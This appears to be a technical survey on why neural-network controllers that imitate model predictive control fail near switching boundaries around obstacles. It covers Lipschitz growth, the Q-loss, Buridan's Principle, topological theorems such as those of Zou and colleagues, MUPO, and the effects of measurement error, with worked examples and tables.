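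Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how networks' slopes grow during training. In a small classification task, the steepest slope at any training point increased 63-fold in a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, and 40-fold in one with 65,536. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the slope was highest near the boundaries between classes, which are the counterpart of a controller's switching boundaries. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, shows theoretically that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant keeps growing as training nears convergence. Slopes probably also grow when a network is trained to drive, but the numbers do not carry over because these results are for classifiers.

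A larger network does not always have a steeper transition. When Khromov and Singh widened image classifiers, the slope rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. In a controller, the slope cannot fall below $D/g$ if the network fits the demonstrations on both sides, but a network too small to fit them has to smooth out the jump.

A network's size also affects how it learns from conflicting recordings. Khromov and Singh imagine a task where the correct output is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, like a choice between left and right. If random labels replace the correct ones, the best output is zero everywhere, so the slope is zero too. In their experiments with image classifiers, the slope rose as they shuffled more labels, then fell once the noise exceeded what the network could memorise. A large driving network trained on conflicting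 recordings may therefore alternate between left and right at neighbouring states, where a smaller one would steer straight on.

Designers can deliberately widen the band by regularising the network. *CLIP* (2021) adds a penalty on the Lipschitz constant to the training loss and proves that a heavier penalty lowers the constant and raises the training error. In the limit of a heavy penalty, the network outputs the same action from every starting position. For the squared error, that action is the average of all the training actions, which is straight ahead if there are equal numbers of left and right passes.

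### The band in the running example

A simple model of the trained network copies the expert outside a band of half-width $b$ around the centre line and crosses the band in a straight line:

$$\pi(y,\tau)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{y}{b}\cdot\dfrac{w-b}{\tau} & \text{if } |y|<b,\\[2ex] \operatorname{sign}(y)\,\dfrac{w-|y|}{\tau} & \text{if } b\le|y|<w.\end{cases}$$

The two formulas agree at $|y|=b$. Inside the band, the slope is $(w-b)/(b\tau)$. Two seconds from the obstacle, the slope is 4.5 per second for $b=0.1$ metres and 0.5 per second for $b=0.5$ metres. A car one centimetre left of the line should move left at 0.495 metres per second, but the network with the narrower band commands 0.045 metres per second and the one with the wider band commands 0.005. Neither command alone guarantees a collision, because the network computes a new action at every step.

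If the slope may not exceed $L$, the width $b$ must be at least $w/(1+L\tau)$. With a limit of 4.5 per second, this minimum is 0.1 metres at two seconds from the obstacle and 0.31 metres at half a second. The band therefore widens as the car approaches the obstacle and has less time to leave the band.

Measuring steepness may not reveal the band. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) distinguishes a controller's global Lipschitz constant from a local one, which covers only the neighbourhood of one state. For $b=0.1$, the local constant is 4.5 inside the band and 0.5 well outside it, so a map of local constants would show the band clearly. For $b=0.5$, the local constant is 0.5 both inside the band and outside it, where the expert's own action changes at that rate. The map would not show this wider band, even though it contains half of the starting positions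 in front of the obstacle.

### Why a low test error can hide a bad band

Inside the band, the model network differs from the expert by $(w/\tau)(1-|y|/b)$. Squaring this and averaging over all offsets in front of the obstacle gives a mean squared error of

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_0^b\frac{w^2}{\tau^2}\Bigl(1-\frac{y}{b}\Bigr)^2dy=\frac{wb}{3\tau^2}.$$

As the band narrows, the average error shrinks, but the largest error does not: right beside the centre line, the network's action still differs from the expert's by almost $w/\tau$. More generally, a continuous network must have an error of at least about half the jump somewhere close to the boundary, because its outputs just either side are nearly equal while the expert's actions differ by $D$. The table shows the model's values two seconds from the obstacle.

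| Half-width $b$ (m) | Slope in the band (1/s) | Command 1 cm left of the line (m/s) | Root-mean-square error (m/s) | Largest error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 0.495 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.5 |

A realistic test set lowers the measured error further. If only one test state in a hundred has an obstacle ahead and the network makes no errors on the rest, the root-mean-square error for $b=0.1$ falls from 0.091 to 0.009 metres per second, which an engineer would probably accept.

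Tang and Hauser found the same mismatch between error and success in a pendulum experiment, reported in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Trajectory Learning by Mixture of Experts*. They trained networks to predict a whole swing-up trajectory from the pendulum's initial angle and speed, then had a tracking controller follow the prediction. Near the switching boundaries, a standard network predicted final angles between two upright positions. Its validation error was 0.046, and 717 of 1,000 runs succeeded. A model that first selected one of ten groups of trajectories had a slightly higher error, 0.051, but all 1,000 runs succeeded. They conclude that regression error can be misleading and recommend judging such models by completed runs.

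Formal guarantees meet the same obstacle. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends a bound on the training error to all states by combining it with the regularity of both controllers and the coverage of the data. In its simplest form the argument runs as follows. If every state has a training state within a distance $\delta$, the network's training error is at most $\varepsilon$, and the network and the expert have Lipschitz constants $L_\theta$ and $L_E$, then

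$$|\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_E(x)|\le\varepsilon+(L_\theta+L_E)\,\delta.$$

An expert that jumps has no finite $L_E$, so this bound is empty for any region that contains a switching boundary.

### Scoring an action by what it leads to

In *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) built a loss from the expert's costs and constraints. They fixed the network's action as the first command of a plan, let the solver optimise the remaining commands, and used the resulting cost $Q(x,u)$ as the loss.

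This reverses the ranking of actions in the running example. Suppose the car is on the centre line two seconds from the obstacle and holds its first action for 0.1 seconds. Starting towards either side at 0.5 metres per second gives a total cost of 0.5. Going straight first gives a total cost of 0.526, because the car then has to cover the same sideways distance in 1.9 seconds. The Q-loss therefore has a minimum on each side and a local maximum at going straight, where the squared error has its minimum.

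Ghezzi and colleagues tested the Q-loss on a cart that balances a pole, with ten trainings per method and 2,000 test starts. From starts as difficult as those in training, 22.5 per cent of runs violated a limit with the squared error and 9.0 per cent with the Q-loss. The average costs hardly differed, at 2.27 and 2.31. This is evidence that the Q-loss helps near constraints, but not that it prevents averaging between manoeuvres, because the cart has no obstacle to pass.

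The main drawback is that training is slow, at about 4 batches per second instead of 152, because the solver has to run again for every new action the network tries. A convex approximation of the loss raised the speed to 15 batches per second, with violations in 8.8 per cent of runs. However, that approximation has only one minimum, near the expert's recorded solution. If the data contain a left and a right pass for the same state, the sum of their two approximate losses will usually be lowest somewhere between the passes, so this version may bring the averaging back.

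Milios and colleagues avoid the repeated optimisation by training two networks in sequence. The first learns the value function from the costs of solved MPC problems. The second is the controller, which learns by minimising

$$\ell\bigl(x,\pi(x)\bigr)+\hat V\bigl(f(x,\pi(x))\bigr),$$

the cost of the current step plus the learned value of the next state. Squared-error training suits the first network because the lowest cost is a single number even where several actions achieve it. Milios and colleagues also use soft constraints, which keep the value function continuous under their assumptions.

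The one-variable problem has the loss $x^2+(x^2-u^2)^2$, which has minima at $u=x$ and $u=-x$ and a local maximum at $u=0$. The cloned network had settled at that maximum. The new method, which used the exact value function for simplicity, came close to one of the two optimal solutions with only 50 samples, and closer with 10,000.

In the second test, a simulated robot had to get round a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 and return to the centre line. It moved 0.05 units per step and chose its heading within 60 degrees either side of straight ahead. Milios and colleagues solved the MPC problem at 3,262 grid points and trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They then ran each controller for 100 steps from 500 random starts and counted the visited states inside the obstacle.

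| Controller | States inside the obstacle | Tracking cost | Constraint cost | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 861 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 3.8 microseconds |
| Milios and colleagues' method | 108 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3.8 microseconds |
| Optimal policy | 185 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.5 milliseconds |

Cloning had the lowest tracking cost of the three controllers, so it would have looked best on that measure alone. Its 861 states inside the obstacle correspond to about 43 runs straight through the middle, or to more runs that clip the edge. The optimal policy spent more steps inside the obstacle than the new method, but its lower constraint cost indicates that its violations were less severe. Some runs started too close to the obstacle for any controller to avoid it.

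The comparison has some weaknesses. The constraint cost comes from the same learned value function used to train the new controller, although the count of states does not depend on that function. Milios and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. The test also does not separate the effect of averaging conflicting recordings from that of crossing between consistent ones. Still, an eightfold reduction in the count is large, and one would expect it if the squared error were the main problem.

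Milios and colleagues also prove that their method is statistically consistent, meaning that as the number of sampled states grows, the trained controller converges to an action that minimises their loss at each state. The proof assumes that the controller network is continuous and can represent at least one optimal policy, so it requires a continuous optimal policy. The one-variable problem has one, $u=x$. In the obstacle task, the best heading switches sides abruptly at the centre line, so the theorem does not cover that experiment.

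A better loss can narrow or move the band, but a continuous controller that passes left from one side and right from the other must still steer straight ahead from some position in between. In the running example, a controller could avoid this by always passing left, which is continuous and safe but suboptimal from starting positions on the right. In some other obstacle problems, no continuous controller is safe from every starting position.

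## When no continuous controller can be safe from every starting position

Suppose a car drives forward at constant speed and a continuous network steers it. Let $F(y_0)$ be the car's offset at the obstacle when it starts at offset $y_0$. If the network passes the obstacle on the left from one start and on the right from another, $F$ is at least $w$ at the first start and at most $-w$ at the second. If $F$ is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem $F(y_0)=0$ for some start between the two, and the car hits the middle of the obstacle. Nearby starts also end in a collision because their values of $F$ are close to zero, so the failing starts fill at least one interval.

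$F$ is continuous because the network is. A digital controller holds each command for a short time $\Delta t$, which moves the car from $y$ to $y+\Delta t\,\pi(y,\tau)$. This step is continuous in $y$, so a whole drive, which is a chain of such steps, is also continuous in its starting position. The argument holds for any amount of training data, any loss function and any number of neurons, as long as the car keeps moving forward and the network uses both sides.

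### Buridan's Principle

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012), first written in 1984, applies the same reasoning to decisions in general. The principle states that nothing can be certain of making a discrete choice within a bounded time if the choice depends on an input with a continuous range of values. It is named after an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the ass walks to one bale from some starting positions and to the other bale from others, then after any length of time there is still a range of starting positions from which it has reached neither.

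Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross before the train or wait for it. When the train comes, the car is on the far side if the driver reached the stop sign early enough, and on the near side if the driver has yet to reach it. The car's position when the train comes is a continuous function of when the driver reaches the sign, so some arrival time puts the car on the track, and because the track has width, a range of arrival times does.

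Lamport argues that telling undecided drivers to stop, as most people suggest, does not solve the problem, because drivers must then decide whether they are undecided. The proof assumes nothing about how the driver decides, so it still holds for any added rule that is continuous. A crossing gate makes an accident less likely but cannot rule it out, since it may come down on a hesitating car and slow it in the path of the train.

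Stopping does prevent the crash in another of Lamport's examples, in which a driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road. The driver can reduce speed continuously according to how close the car will come to the tree, so that a car heading straight for it stops in front of it, though it may then stand there for a long time. This works because the positions that the car reaches from different starts can form a curve that bends round in front of the tree, whereas at the crossing the car can only get from the near side to the far side over the track.

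The car in the running example can't brake because its forward speed is fixed. A network that also controls the brakes could be continuous and never collide if it learned to brake in front of obstacles. But if the expert it imitates always drives past them, the recordings contain no examples of this braking to copy.

Having more ways round the obstacle does not help either. An aeroplane flying towards a balloon can pass above or below it as well as to either side, so it can change gradually from a left pass to a right pass by going over the top. Lamport shows that some start still leads to a collision if the aeroplane cannot stop and if, from far enough to any side, it passes the balloon on that side. Flights from a rectangle of such starts cross the balloon's vertical plane in a closed curve around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a single start, the curve shrinks continuously to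 a point, so it must cross the balloon on the way.

### Two theorems about controllers with a deadline

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved two related theorems for driving and robotics. Reinforcement learning trains a controller (a "policy") by trial and error to earn a reward, and the safe version adds constraints such as avoiding obstacles. The theorems do not depend on the training method, so they also apply to networks that copy an MPC expert. They require that from every state in a set of starts, the controller satisfies

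$$\dot x=f(x,\pi(x)),\qquad h(x(t))\le 0\ \text{ for } 0\le t\le T,\qquad x(T)\in X_{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $h\le 0$ means the state is safe, $T$ is the deadline, and $f$ and $\pi$ have finite Lipschitz constants. Zou and colleagues call a set contractible if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. This differs from the usual meaning in topology.

Both proofs start from a closed loop of starting states. If a car sets off from each state at the same time, neighbouring cars stay close under a continuous controller, so the loop they form stretches and bends but never breaks. Because the controller is safe, the loop never crosses the obstacle. At time $T$ it lies inside the goal set, and if that set is contractible, the loop can shrink to a point there. The original loop could therefore shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle.

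No continuous controller can be safe from every starting position if those positions surround the obstacle. Zou and colleagues conclude that no continuous policy is feasible when the set of starts is not contractible (it cannot be continuously shrunk to a point within itself) but the goal set is. For example, a robot that must reach a charging point from anywhere in a hall with a pillar in the middle has to switch from going round one way to going round the other somewhere on the far side of the pillar from the charging point.

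The other theorem applies when the best plans pass the obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others. A left pass, a path across the goal set, a right pass in reverse and a path through the starts in between form a loop around the obstacle. The trajectories of a continuous policy that is safe and on time cannot contain such a loop, so the policy has to pass on the same side from both starts and cannot match the optimum. The theorem applies to the car in the running example as long as all its starts are close enough to the centre line for it to pass on either side.

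Zou and colleagues write that where no continuous policy is feasible, any continuous policy will inevitably violate the safety constraints from some starting positions. This is stronger than what they prove, because a robot that stops behind the pillar misses the deadline without hitting anything. Their conditions also leave out some cases where a collision is unavoidable. In three dimensions, any loop around a ball can slide off it, so the theorems do not apply to the aeroplane and the balloon, though Lamport's argument does.

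### Simulations, a robot and a policy that can jump

Zou and colleagues developed multimodal policy optimisation (MUPO) to train a controller whose actions can jump. Its network outputs two Gaussian distributions over actions and a probability for each. When driving, the controller uses the mean of the more probable distribution. Both means vary continuously with the state, but the chosen action jumps where the two probabilities are equal. A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant discourages steep changes in either mean that would approximate the jump.

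The training objective has to keep both manoeuvres available. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and depends on the order in which they are compared. With one order, training tends to settle on a single manoeuvre, while the other order favours covering both. MUPO combines the two orders and gradually reduces to zero the weight of the one that favours covering both manoeuvres.

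Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with SAC and DSAC, two reinforcement-learning methods that produce continuous policies, in two simulated tasks. In one, the car had to go around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, it had to go ahead of or give way to a vehicle approaching from the left at constant speed. From random starts, MUPO and DSAC earned similarly high rewards, and both appeared to satisfy the safety constraints.

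Zou and colleagues found the difference when they varied the starting position systematically. Near the middle of the road, the continuous policies steered almost straight ahead, while MUPO's steering jumped from one side to the other. The researchers then ran the obstacle task from starts at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres. MUPO's policy switched sides within this range, while DSAC's steering changed smoothly and led to constraint violations. The failing starts made up a tiny fraction of the state space, at a scale below a centimetre, which explains why the random tests had missed them.

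They also tested a mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started from a central position. With the MUPO policy, it avoided the obstacle from every position tested. This shows that the failure occurs on real hardware, but not how often. Neither experiment shows that a continuous policy had to fail. If all the starting positions were in front of the obstacle and within reach of both sides, a continuous policy that always passed on the right would also have been safe.

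### Earlier results in control theory

Control theorists had described the obstruction underlying such jumps long before Zou and colleagues, who present their work as the first to identify the mechanism. Sontag's 1999 survey, *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates it with a drawing of a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle, and explains that the dog must make a discontinuous decision somewhere. The formal reason is a theorem by Milnor, which implies that if a continuous controller brings a system to rest at a goal, the set of starting positions from which it succeeds cannot have a hole. A plane with an obstacle cut out of it does have a hole, so no continuous controller can reach the goal from every starting position outside the obstacle.

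Farber (2001), in *Topological complexity of motion planning*, proved a similar result for planners that receive a start and a goal and return a path. A planner whose path varies continuously with both exists only if the whole space can shrink to a point within itself. This is because, with the start fixed, running the planner's paths to every possible goal backwards at once shrinks the space to the starting point. Farber also counted how many continuous rules a planner needs when one is not enough. A circle needs two, and so does a plane with one round obstacle, because the free space around the obstacle can be deformed into a circle without changing the count.

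Research on robot navigation reached the same obstruction through "navigation functions". In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) constructed these functions for spaces with ball-shaped obstacles. A navigation function is like a landscape with the goal at its lowest point and obstacles on high ground, so a robot can navigate by going downhill. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems* credits this line of work with showing that every obstacle creates at least one saddle, a point where the ground is level but not at its lowest. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) already called the obstruction well known. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, derived a test that any system must pass for a continuous safe controller to exist.

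*Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) had already linked topological obstructions to the failures of a trained controller that steered left or right round an obstacle, though that controller crashed only when there was measurement error. Zou and colleagues' contribution therefore seems narrower than they claim. It consists of theorems for constrained problems with a deadline, the link to continuous policies in safe reinforcement learning, and a training method with experiments.

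Much of the earlier theory also reaches a milder conclusion, because it concerns whether the robot eventually reaches the goal, and a robot that fails may simply get stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example with one circular obstacle and a safety filter, which changes the controller's command when it would lead into the obstacle. Before training, the filtered controller had a resting point on the obstacle's edge that attracted robots from a region of starting positions. After training, every simulated robot reached the goal without a collision. The paths suggested that one resting point remained but was unstable, which is the best possible outcome for a linear controller with such a filter.

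A continuous controller can also fail when there is no obstacle. Sontag's example is a shopping trolley, which, like a car, cannot move sideways. To reach a spot directly beside it, the trolley must first turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and no continuous controller that depends only on the current state can bring it to rest there from every nearby start. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) points out a related limit: because headings form a circle, a continuous controller running in continuous time cannot reach a given position and heading from all others.

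### Changing the assumptions

The simplest way to avoid the collision is to give up one side. In the running example, the rule

$$u=-\frac{\max(0,\,w+y)}{\tau}$$

always passes on the right, provided that the car can move sideways fast enough. Two seconds from the obstacle, a car 0.9 metres left of the centre line then has a cost of 1.805, compared with 0.005 for passing on the left. Averaged over all starts in front of the obstacle, the rule costs four times as much as the optimum.

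Lamport considers fixed rules of this kind impractical, because no driver would go to the right of a tree that stands at the right-hand edge of the road. On a wide road, the rule may be impossible to follow. Suppose a car is two seconds from the obstacle and can move sideways at no more than 2 metres per second, so it can shift by at most 4 metres. If it starts 3.5 metres left of the obstacle's centre line, it would have to move 4.5 metres to pass on the right, so it has to pass on the left. By symmetry, a car that starts 3.5 metres to the right has to pass on the right. The intermediate value theorem then implies that no continuous controller can safely handle both starts and every start between them at constant forward speed.

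Random disturbances alone do not solve the problem. For any given sequence of small pushes, the car's final position still depends continuously on its starting position, so some starting position still fails, though a different one for each sequence. Lamport compares this to a ball placed at random on a knife edge, where vibrations are as likely to keep the ball from falling as to make it fall.

Noise is more useful when there is no deadline. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) combines a smooth pull towards the goal with noise that fades to zero there, and proves that the system reaches the goal with probability one. The noise eventually frees the robot from any place where it would otherwise get stuck. However, the robot in this model bounces off obstacles unharmed, and an obstacle with a hollow in it may hold the robot for a long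 time, neither of which is acceptable for a moving car.

The controller would be safer if it chose "always left" or "always right" at random before setting off, with a probability that varies gradually with the starting position. Either choice is safe from any start where both sides are within reach. The controller has to keep to that choice, because if it chose again at every step near the centre line, the left and right commands would tend to cancel out.

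Memory helps only if the remembered choice can change abruptly. A recurrent network passes numbers from one time step to the next. If these numbers change continuously and have the same values at the start of each drive, the final position is still a continuous function of the starting position. The theorem does not apply to a controller that stores "left" or "right" as one of two separate values. Berkane and colleagues' hybrid controller combines continuous steering with a stored mode of this kind.

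Discontinuous selection, as in MUPO or in Lee and colleagues' choice by sign, removes the continuity assumption. Strictly speaking, Buridan's Principle still applies, because the computer has to turn a continuous voltage into a number, and the circuit that does this occasionally takes too long to settle on a value. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the probability of this falls exponentially with the time allowed, so engineers can make it negligible. Measurement error can still make the selector alternate between manoeuvres.

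### How many starts fail without noise

An ordinary network has none of these escapes, but it may still fail from very few starts. In the running example, the model network from the previous section has a transition band of half-width $b$. Let $T$ be the time to the obstacle at the start, $u_{\max}$ the car's maximum lateral speed, and $k=(w-b)/b$. Inside the band, the car moves according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{k}{\tau}\,y,\qquad \tau=T-t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=y_0\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)^{k}.$$

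A car exactly on the centre line never leaves it. From any other start, the car drifts away from the line, slowly at first and then faster. It reaches the edge of the band when the remaining time is

$$\tau_b=T\left(\frac{|y_0|}{b}\right)^{1/k}.$$

From there it still has to move $w-b$ metres sideways, which requires a lateral speed of $(w-b)/\tau_b$. If this exceeds $u_{\max}$, the car has left the band too late. It therefore collides whenever

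$$|y_0|<b\left(\frac{w-b}{u_{\max}T}\right)^{k}.$$

The table gives this distance and the share of starting positions in front of the obstacle that fail, for $w=1$ metre, $T=2$ seconds and $u_{\max}=2$ metres per second.

| Half-width of the band $b$ (m) | Exponent $k$ | Collision if the start is closer to the centre line than | Share of starts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.00015 mm | 1 in 6.8 million |
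| 0.2 | 4 | 0.32 mm | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 5.1 mm | 1 in 195 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62.5 mm | 1 in 16 |

A steeper network thus fails from far fewer starting positions. With $b=0.1$, a car that starts one centimetre left of the line leaves the band after 0.45 seconds and passes the obstacle at a lateral speed of 0.58 metres per second, only slightly faster than the expert's 0.495. With $b=0.5$, the same car is only 20 centimetres from the line a tenth of a second before it reaches the obstacle. Even at full lateral speed from then on, it hits the obstacle 40 centimetres from the centre.

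The steeper network also benefits more from extra time. If the car starts four seconds from the obstacle instead of two, the collision distance halves for $b=0.5$ but shrinks by a factor of 512 for $b=0.1$.

The smallest figure in the table is optimistic, because the model network becomes steeper as the obstacle approaches. With $b=0.1$, its slope rises from 4.5 per second at two seconds to 18 per second at half a second. If the slope can never exceed $L$, the distance between two cars grows by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$ during the drive. Every start within

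$$w\,e^{-LT}$$

of the one that ends at the obstacle's centre must then lead to a collision as well. For $L=4.5$ per second this distance is 0.12 millimetres, about 800 times the figure in the table, and for $L=0.5$ it is 37 centimetres. Even 0.12 millimetres is far smaller than the error of most position sensors, so a car that starts outside the collision interval may still measure itself to be on the other side of the line.

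## How small errors near a switching boundary lead to a collision

If a measurement puts the car on the wrong side of the centre line, the car may change sides once and pass the obstacle safely. It may also change sides too late to finish the manoeuvre, or keep switching sides until it hits the obstacle.

### Changing sides in time or too late

A single early change adds very little to the total cost. Suppose the car in the running example is two seconds from the obstacle and 2 centimetres left of the line, but a sensor error makes it appear 2 centimetres to the right. The expert starts a right pass, and a tenth of a second later the car is actually 2.9 centimetres to the right of the line. If the readings are accurate from then on, the expert keeps passing on the right. The total cost is 0.52 instead of 0.48.

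The faster the car can move sideways, the later it can safely change sides. If it can instantly reach a maximum lateral speed of 2 metres per second, a car 5 centimetres left of the line needs 0.475 seconds to clear the obstacle on the left and 0.525 seconds on the right. Switching from left to right therefore turns a safe pass into a collision only during the 0.05 seconds when the car still has time to pass on the left but not on the right.

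Inertia widens this window. Suppose instead that the car can accelerate sideways at up to 4 metres per second squared and is already moving left at 0.5 metres per second. Finishing the left pass then takes 0.58 seconds, while switching to the right and passing there takes 0.86 seconds. If the steering also responds 0.2 seconds after each measurement, the car drifts further left during that delay, and the last safe moment to switch is 1.09 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle.

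At 10 metres per second, the car travels about 11 metres in 1.09 seconds, so it can no longer change sides within 11 metres of the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, that distance is about 22 metres. If the camera detects obstacles from 20 metres away, the slower car has almost a second in which it can still change sides, but the faster car can't change sides once it has started to the left.

A small error rarely reverses the choice late, because by then the expert has moved the car well away from the line. Under the expert, a car that starts beside the line with two seconds left is 57 centimetres to one side when 0.86 seconds remain. An error of a few centimetres can reverse the choice that late only if something has kept the car near the line, such as late detection, a wide transition band or earlier reversals. For example, the model network with a band half-width of 0.5 metres moves a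 car that starts 1 centimetre from the line to only 2.3 centimetres from it in the same time.

Rapid, repeated reversals, which engineers call chattering, can cause a collision even if each one is harmless alone. A car that alternates between equal speeds to the left and right has an average lateral velocity of zero, so it stays near the line. Once less than half a second remains, it cannot clear either side even at 2 metres per second.

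### Errors that follow the car and errors that average out

Suppose the controller receives a reading $\hat y=y+n$, where the error $n$ has size at most $e$. An adversary who knows the true offset $y$ can choose $n=-y$ whenever $|y|\le e$, so that the reading is always zero. A symmetric continuous controller then commands no lateral movement, and the car drives straight into the obstacle. This happens however steep the controller is, because the reading never changes. A continuous controller that is not symmetric still commands zero at some reading between those that send the car left and those that send it right, and the adversary can report that reading instead.

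With an error of at most 5 centimetres, the adversary can cause a collision from every start within 5 centimetres of the line. These make up 1 in 20 of the starts in front of the obstacle. Without error, the model network with a half-width of 0.1 metres failed from 1 in 6.8 million starts.

The expert never commands zero in front of the obstacle, so the adversary has to make it reverse its command at every step. This takes an error of just over half the distance that the car moves sideways in one step. With ten decisions per second, the required error is 2.5 centimetres at two seconds from the obstacle and 5 centimetres at one second. An adversary limited to 5 centimetres can no longer control the car from about a second before the obstacle, which leaves enough time to pass. With 100 decisions per second, the steps are a tenth as long, and the same adversary can control the car until it is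 too late to pass.

Random errors are far less dangerous. Let $n$ take a new value at every step, uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $e$ and independent of earlier values. The expert's command for a reading $\hat y$ is $(w\,\operatorname{sign}\hat y-\hat y)/\tau$. When the car is within $e$ of the line, the reading is positive with probability $(e+y)/2e$, so the average command is

$$\bar u(y)=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(w\,\frac{e+y}{2e}-w\,\frac{e-y}{2e}-y\right)=\frac{y}{e}\cdot\frac{w-e}{\tau}.$$

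This is the model network's formula with $b=e$. Fast random error makes the expert, which switches abruptly, behave on average like a continuous network with a transition band as wide as the error. The table compares the two kinds of error for a car that starts two seconds from the obstacle and can move sideways at up to 2 metres per second. Its values apply when decisions are rapid, and they exclude errors in the car's final aim, which a safety margin of $e$ would offset.

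| Largest error $e$ (m) | Starts that fail with fast random error | Starts that fail with a cancelling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 6.8 million | 1 in 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 195 | 3 in 10 |

The random column is slightly pessimistic when decisions are less frequent, because the scatter of individual commands pushes a car off the exact centre line. If a network has its own band, the larger of $b$ and $e$ sets the average slope at the centre, so random errors smaller than the band don't change the average command there.

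A constant bias causes no reversals either. It shifts the switching boundary sideways, so different starts fail, but the number of failures does not increase. The car also ends up off its intended path by the amount of the bias. Errors are dangerous when they persist and change with the car's position.

Sensor rounding can produce such an error without an attacker. If a sensor rounds the offset to the nearest 10 centimetres, every position within 5 centimetres of the line reads as zero, and a symmetric network steers straight ahead from all of them. An expert that breaks ties in favour of the right would steer right immediately. A camera network has a similar weakness if small sideways shifts barely change its image, and someone who can alter the image may be able to produce the cancelling error deliberately.

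### Why faster decisions can make the problem worse

Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues showed in *Hybrid MPC* (2007) that this weakness affects any controller that acts only on the current reading. They consider a vehicle with a top speed of 1 and a time δ between decisions, so it moves at most δ from one decision to the next. From some positions it passes above an obstacle, and from others it passes below. Suppose the vehicle is at a position $x$ that leads above, less than δ from the boundary between the two sets of positions. Then some position $z$ less than δ from $x$ leads below, and a measurement error of $z-x$ makes the controller act as if the vehicle were at $z$.

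If this action takes the vehicle across the boundary, the vehicle has moved less than δ. If the vehicle stays on the upper side, the position it would have reached from $z$ is on the lower side and less than δ away, so the boundary lies between the two positions. Either way, the vehicle ends the step within δ of the boundary, and another small error can keep it there. A sequence of errors no larger than δ can therefore hold the vehicle on the wrong side of the obstacle or make it crash. As decisions become more frequent, the error that the controller can tolerate shrinks towards zero. A controller that heads for one target with no obstacle in the way does not have this problem.

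Tuna and colleagues also simulated a vehicle with a constant forward speed of 1. To avoid an obstacle, it had to move at least 0.5 to either side before travelling 1.5 forward. Its controller, equivalent to standard MPC, could only move it left or right at speed 1. The measurement error was drawn uniformly at random between −0.8 and 0.8, so it could exceed the obstacle's half-width.

| Time between decisions | Crashes in 50,000 runs | Average changes of side per run |
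|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,110 | 2.61 |
| 0.01 | 5,927 | 26.1 |
| 0.001 | 6,125 | 263 |

Deciding a hundred times as often multiplied the changes of side by a hundred but raised the crashes by only a fifth, so the number of changes is a poor measure of danger when the error is random. The averaging argument explains why the crashes level off. With very frequent decisions, the vehicle drifts away from the centre line at an average speed of $y/0.8$. Its offset therefore grows by a factor of $e^{1.5/0.8}\approx6.5$, and it crashes if it starts within about 0.077 of the line. Tuna and colleagues do not state the standard deviation of their normally distributed starting positions, but a value of 0.5 would put about 12 per cent of them in that strip, which matches the last row.

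A moving obstacle can cause endless reversals even without measurement error. In another simulation by Tuna and colleagues, the obstacle followed the vehicle sideways with a delay of one step. Whenever the vehicle set off round one side, the obstacle moved across and made the other side the better choice. With standard MPC, the vehicle never reached its target. Tuna and colleagues compare the obstacle's movement to a large error in the measured distance, and propose controllers with memory to solve the problem.

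Some discontinuous controllers tolerate measurement errors that change little over time. Ancona and Bressan (2001), in *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, study controllers built from overlapping patches in a fixed order of priority. Each patch has its own control law, which drives the state inwards at the patch's edge. They prove that if the total variation of the measurement error (the sum of all its movements up and down) is small enough, every path stays close to one the controller could have produced without error.

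The expert in the running example fits this pattern, with "move right" as the default and "move left" taking priority where $y>0$. To hold the expert near the line from two seconds until half a second before the obstacle, the adversary's error must change by about one step length at every step. These changes add up to $w\ln 4$, or 1.4 metres, however short the steps are. An error of a few millimetres can hold the expert there if it changes fast enough, but a slow drift of a few centimetres cannot.

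### When arbitrarily small disturbances defeat MPC

In the cases above, a slow enough controller tolerates some error. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, found nonlinear MPC controllers that tolerate none. These controllers bring the system to its target when there are no disturbances, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the system far from it forever, even though the optimisation problem always has a solution. The examples involve limits on the state, or a short horizon combined with a requirement on the plan's final state.

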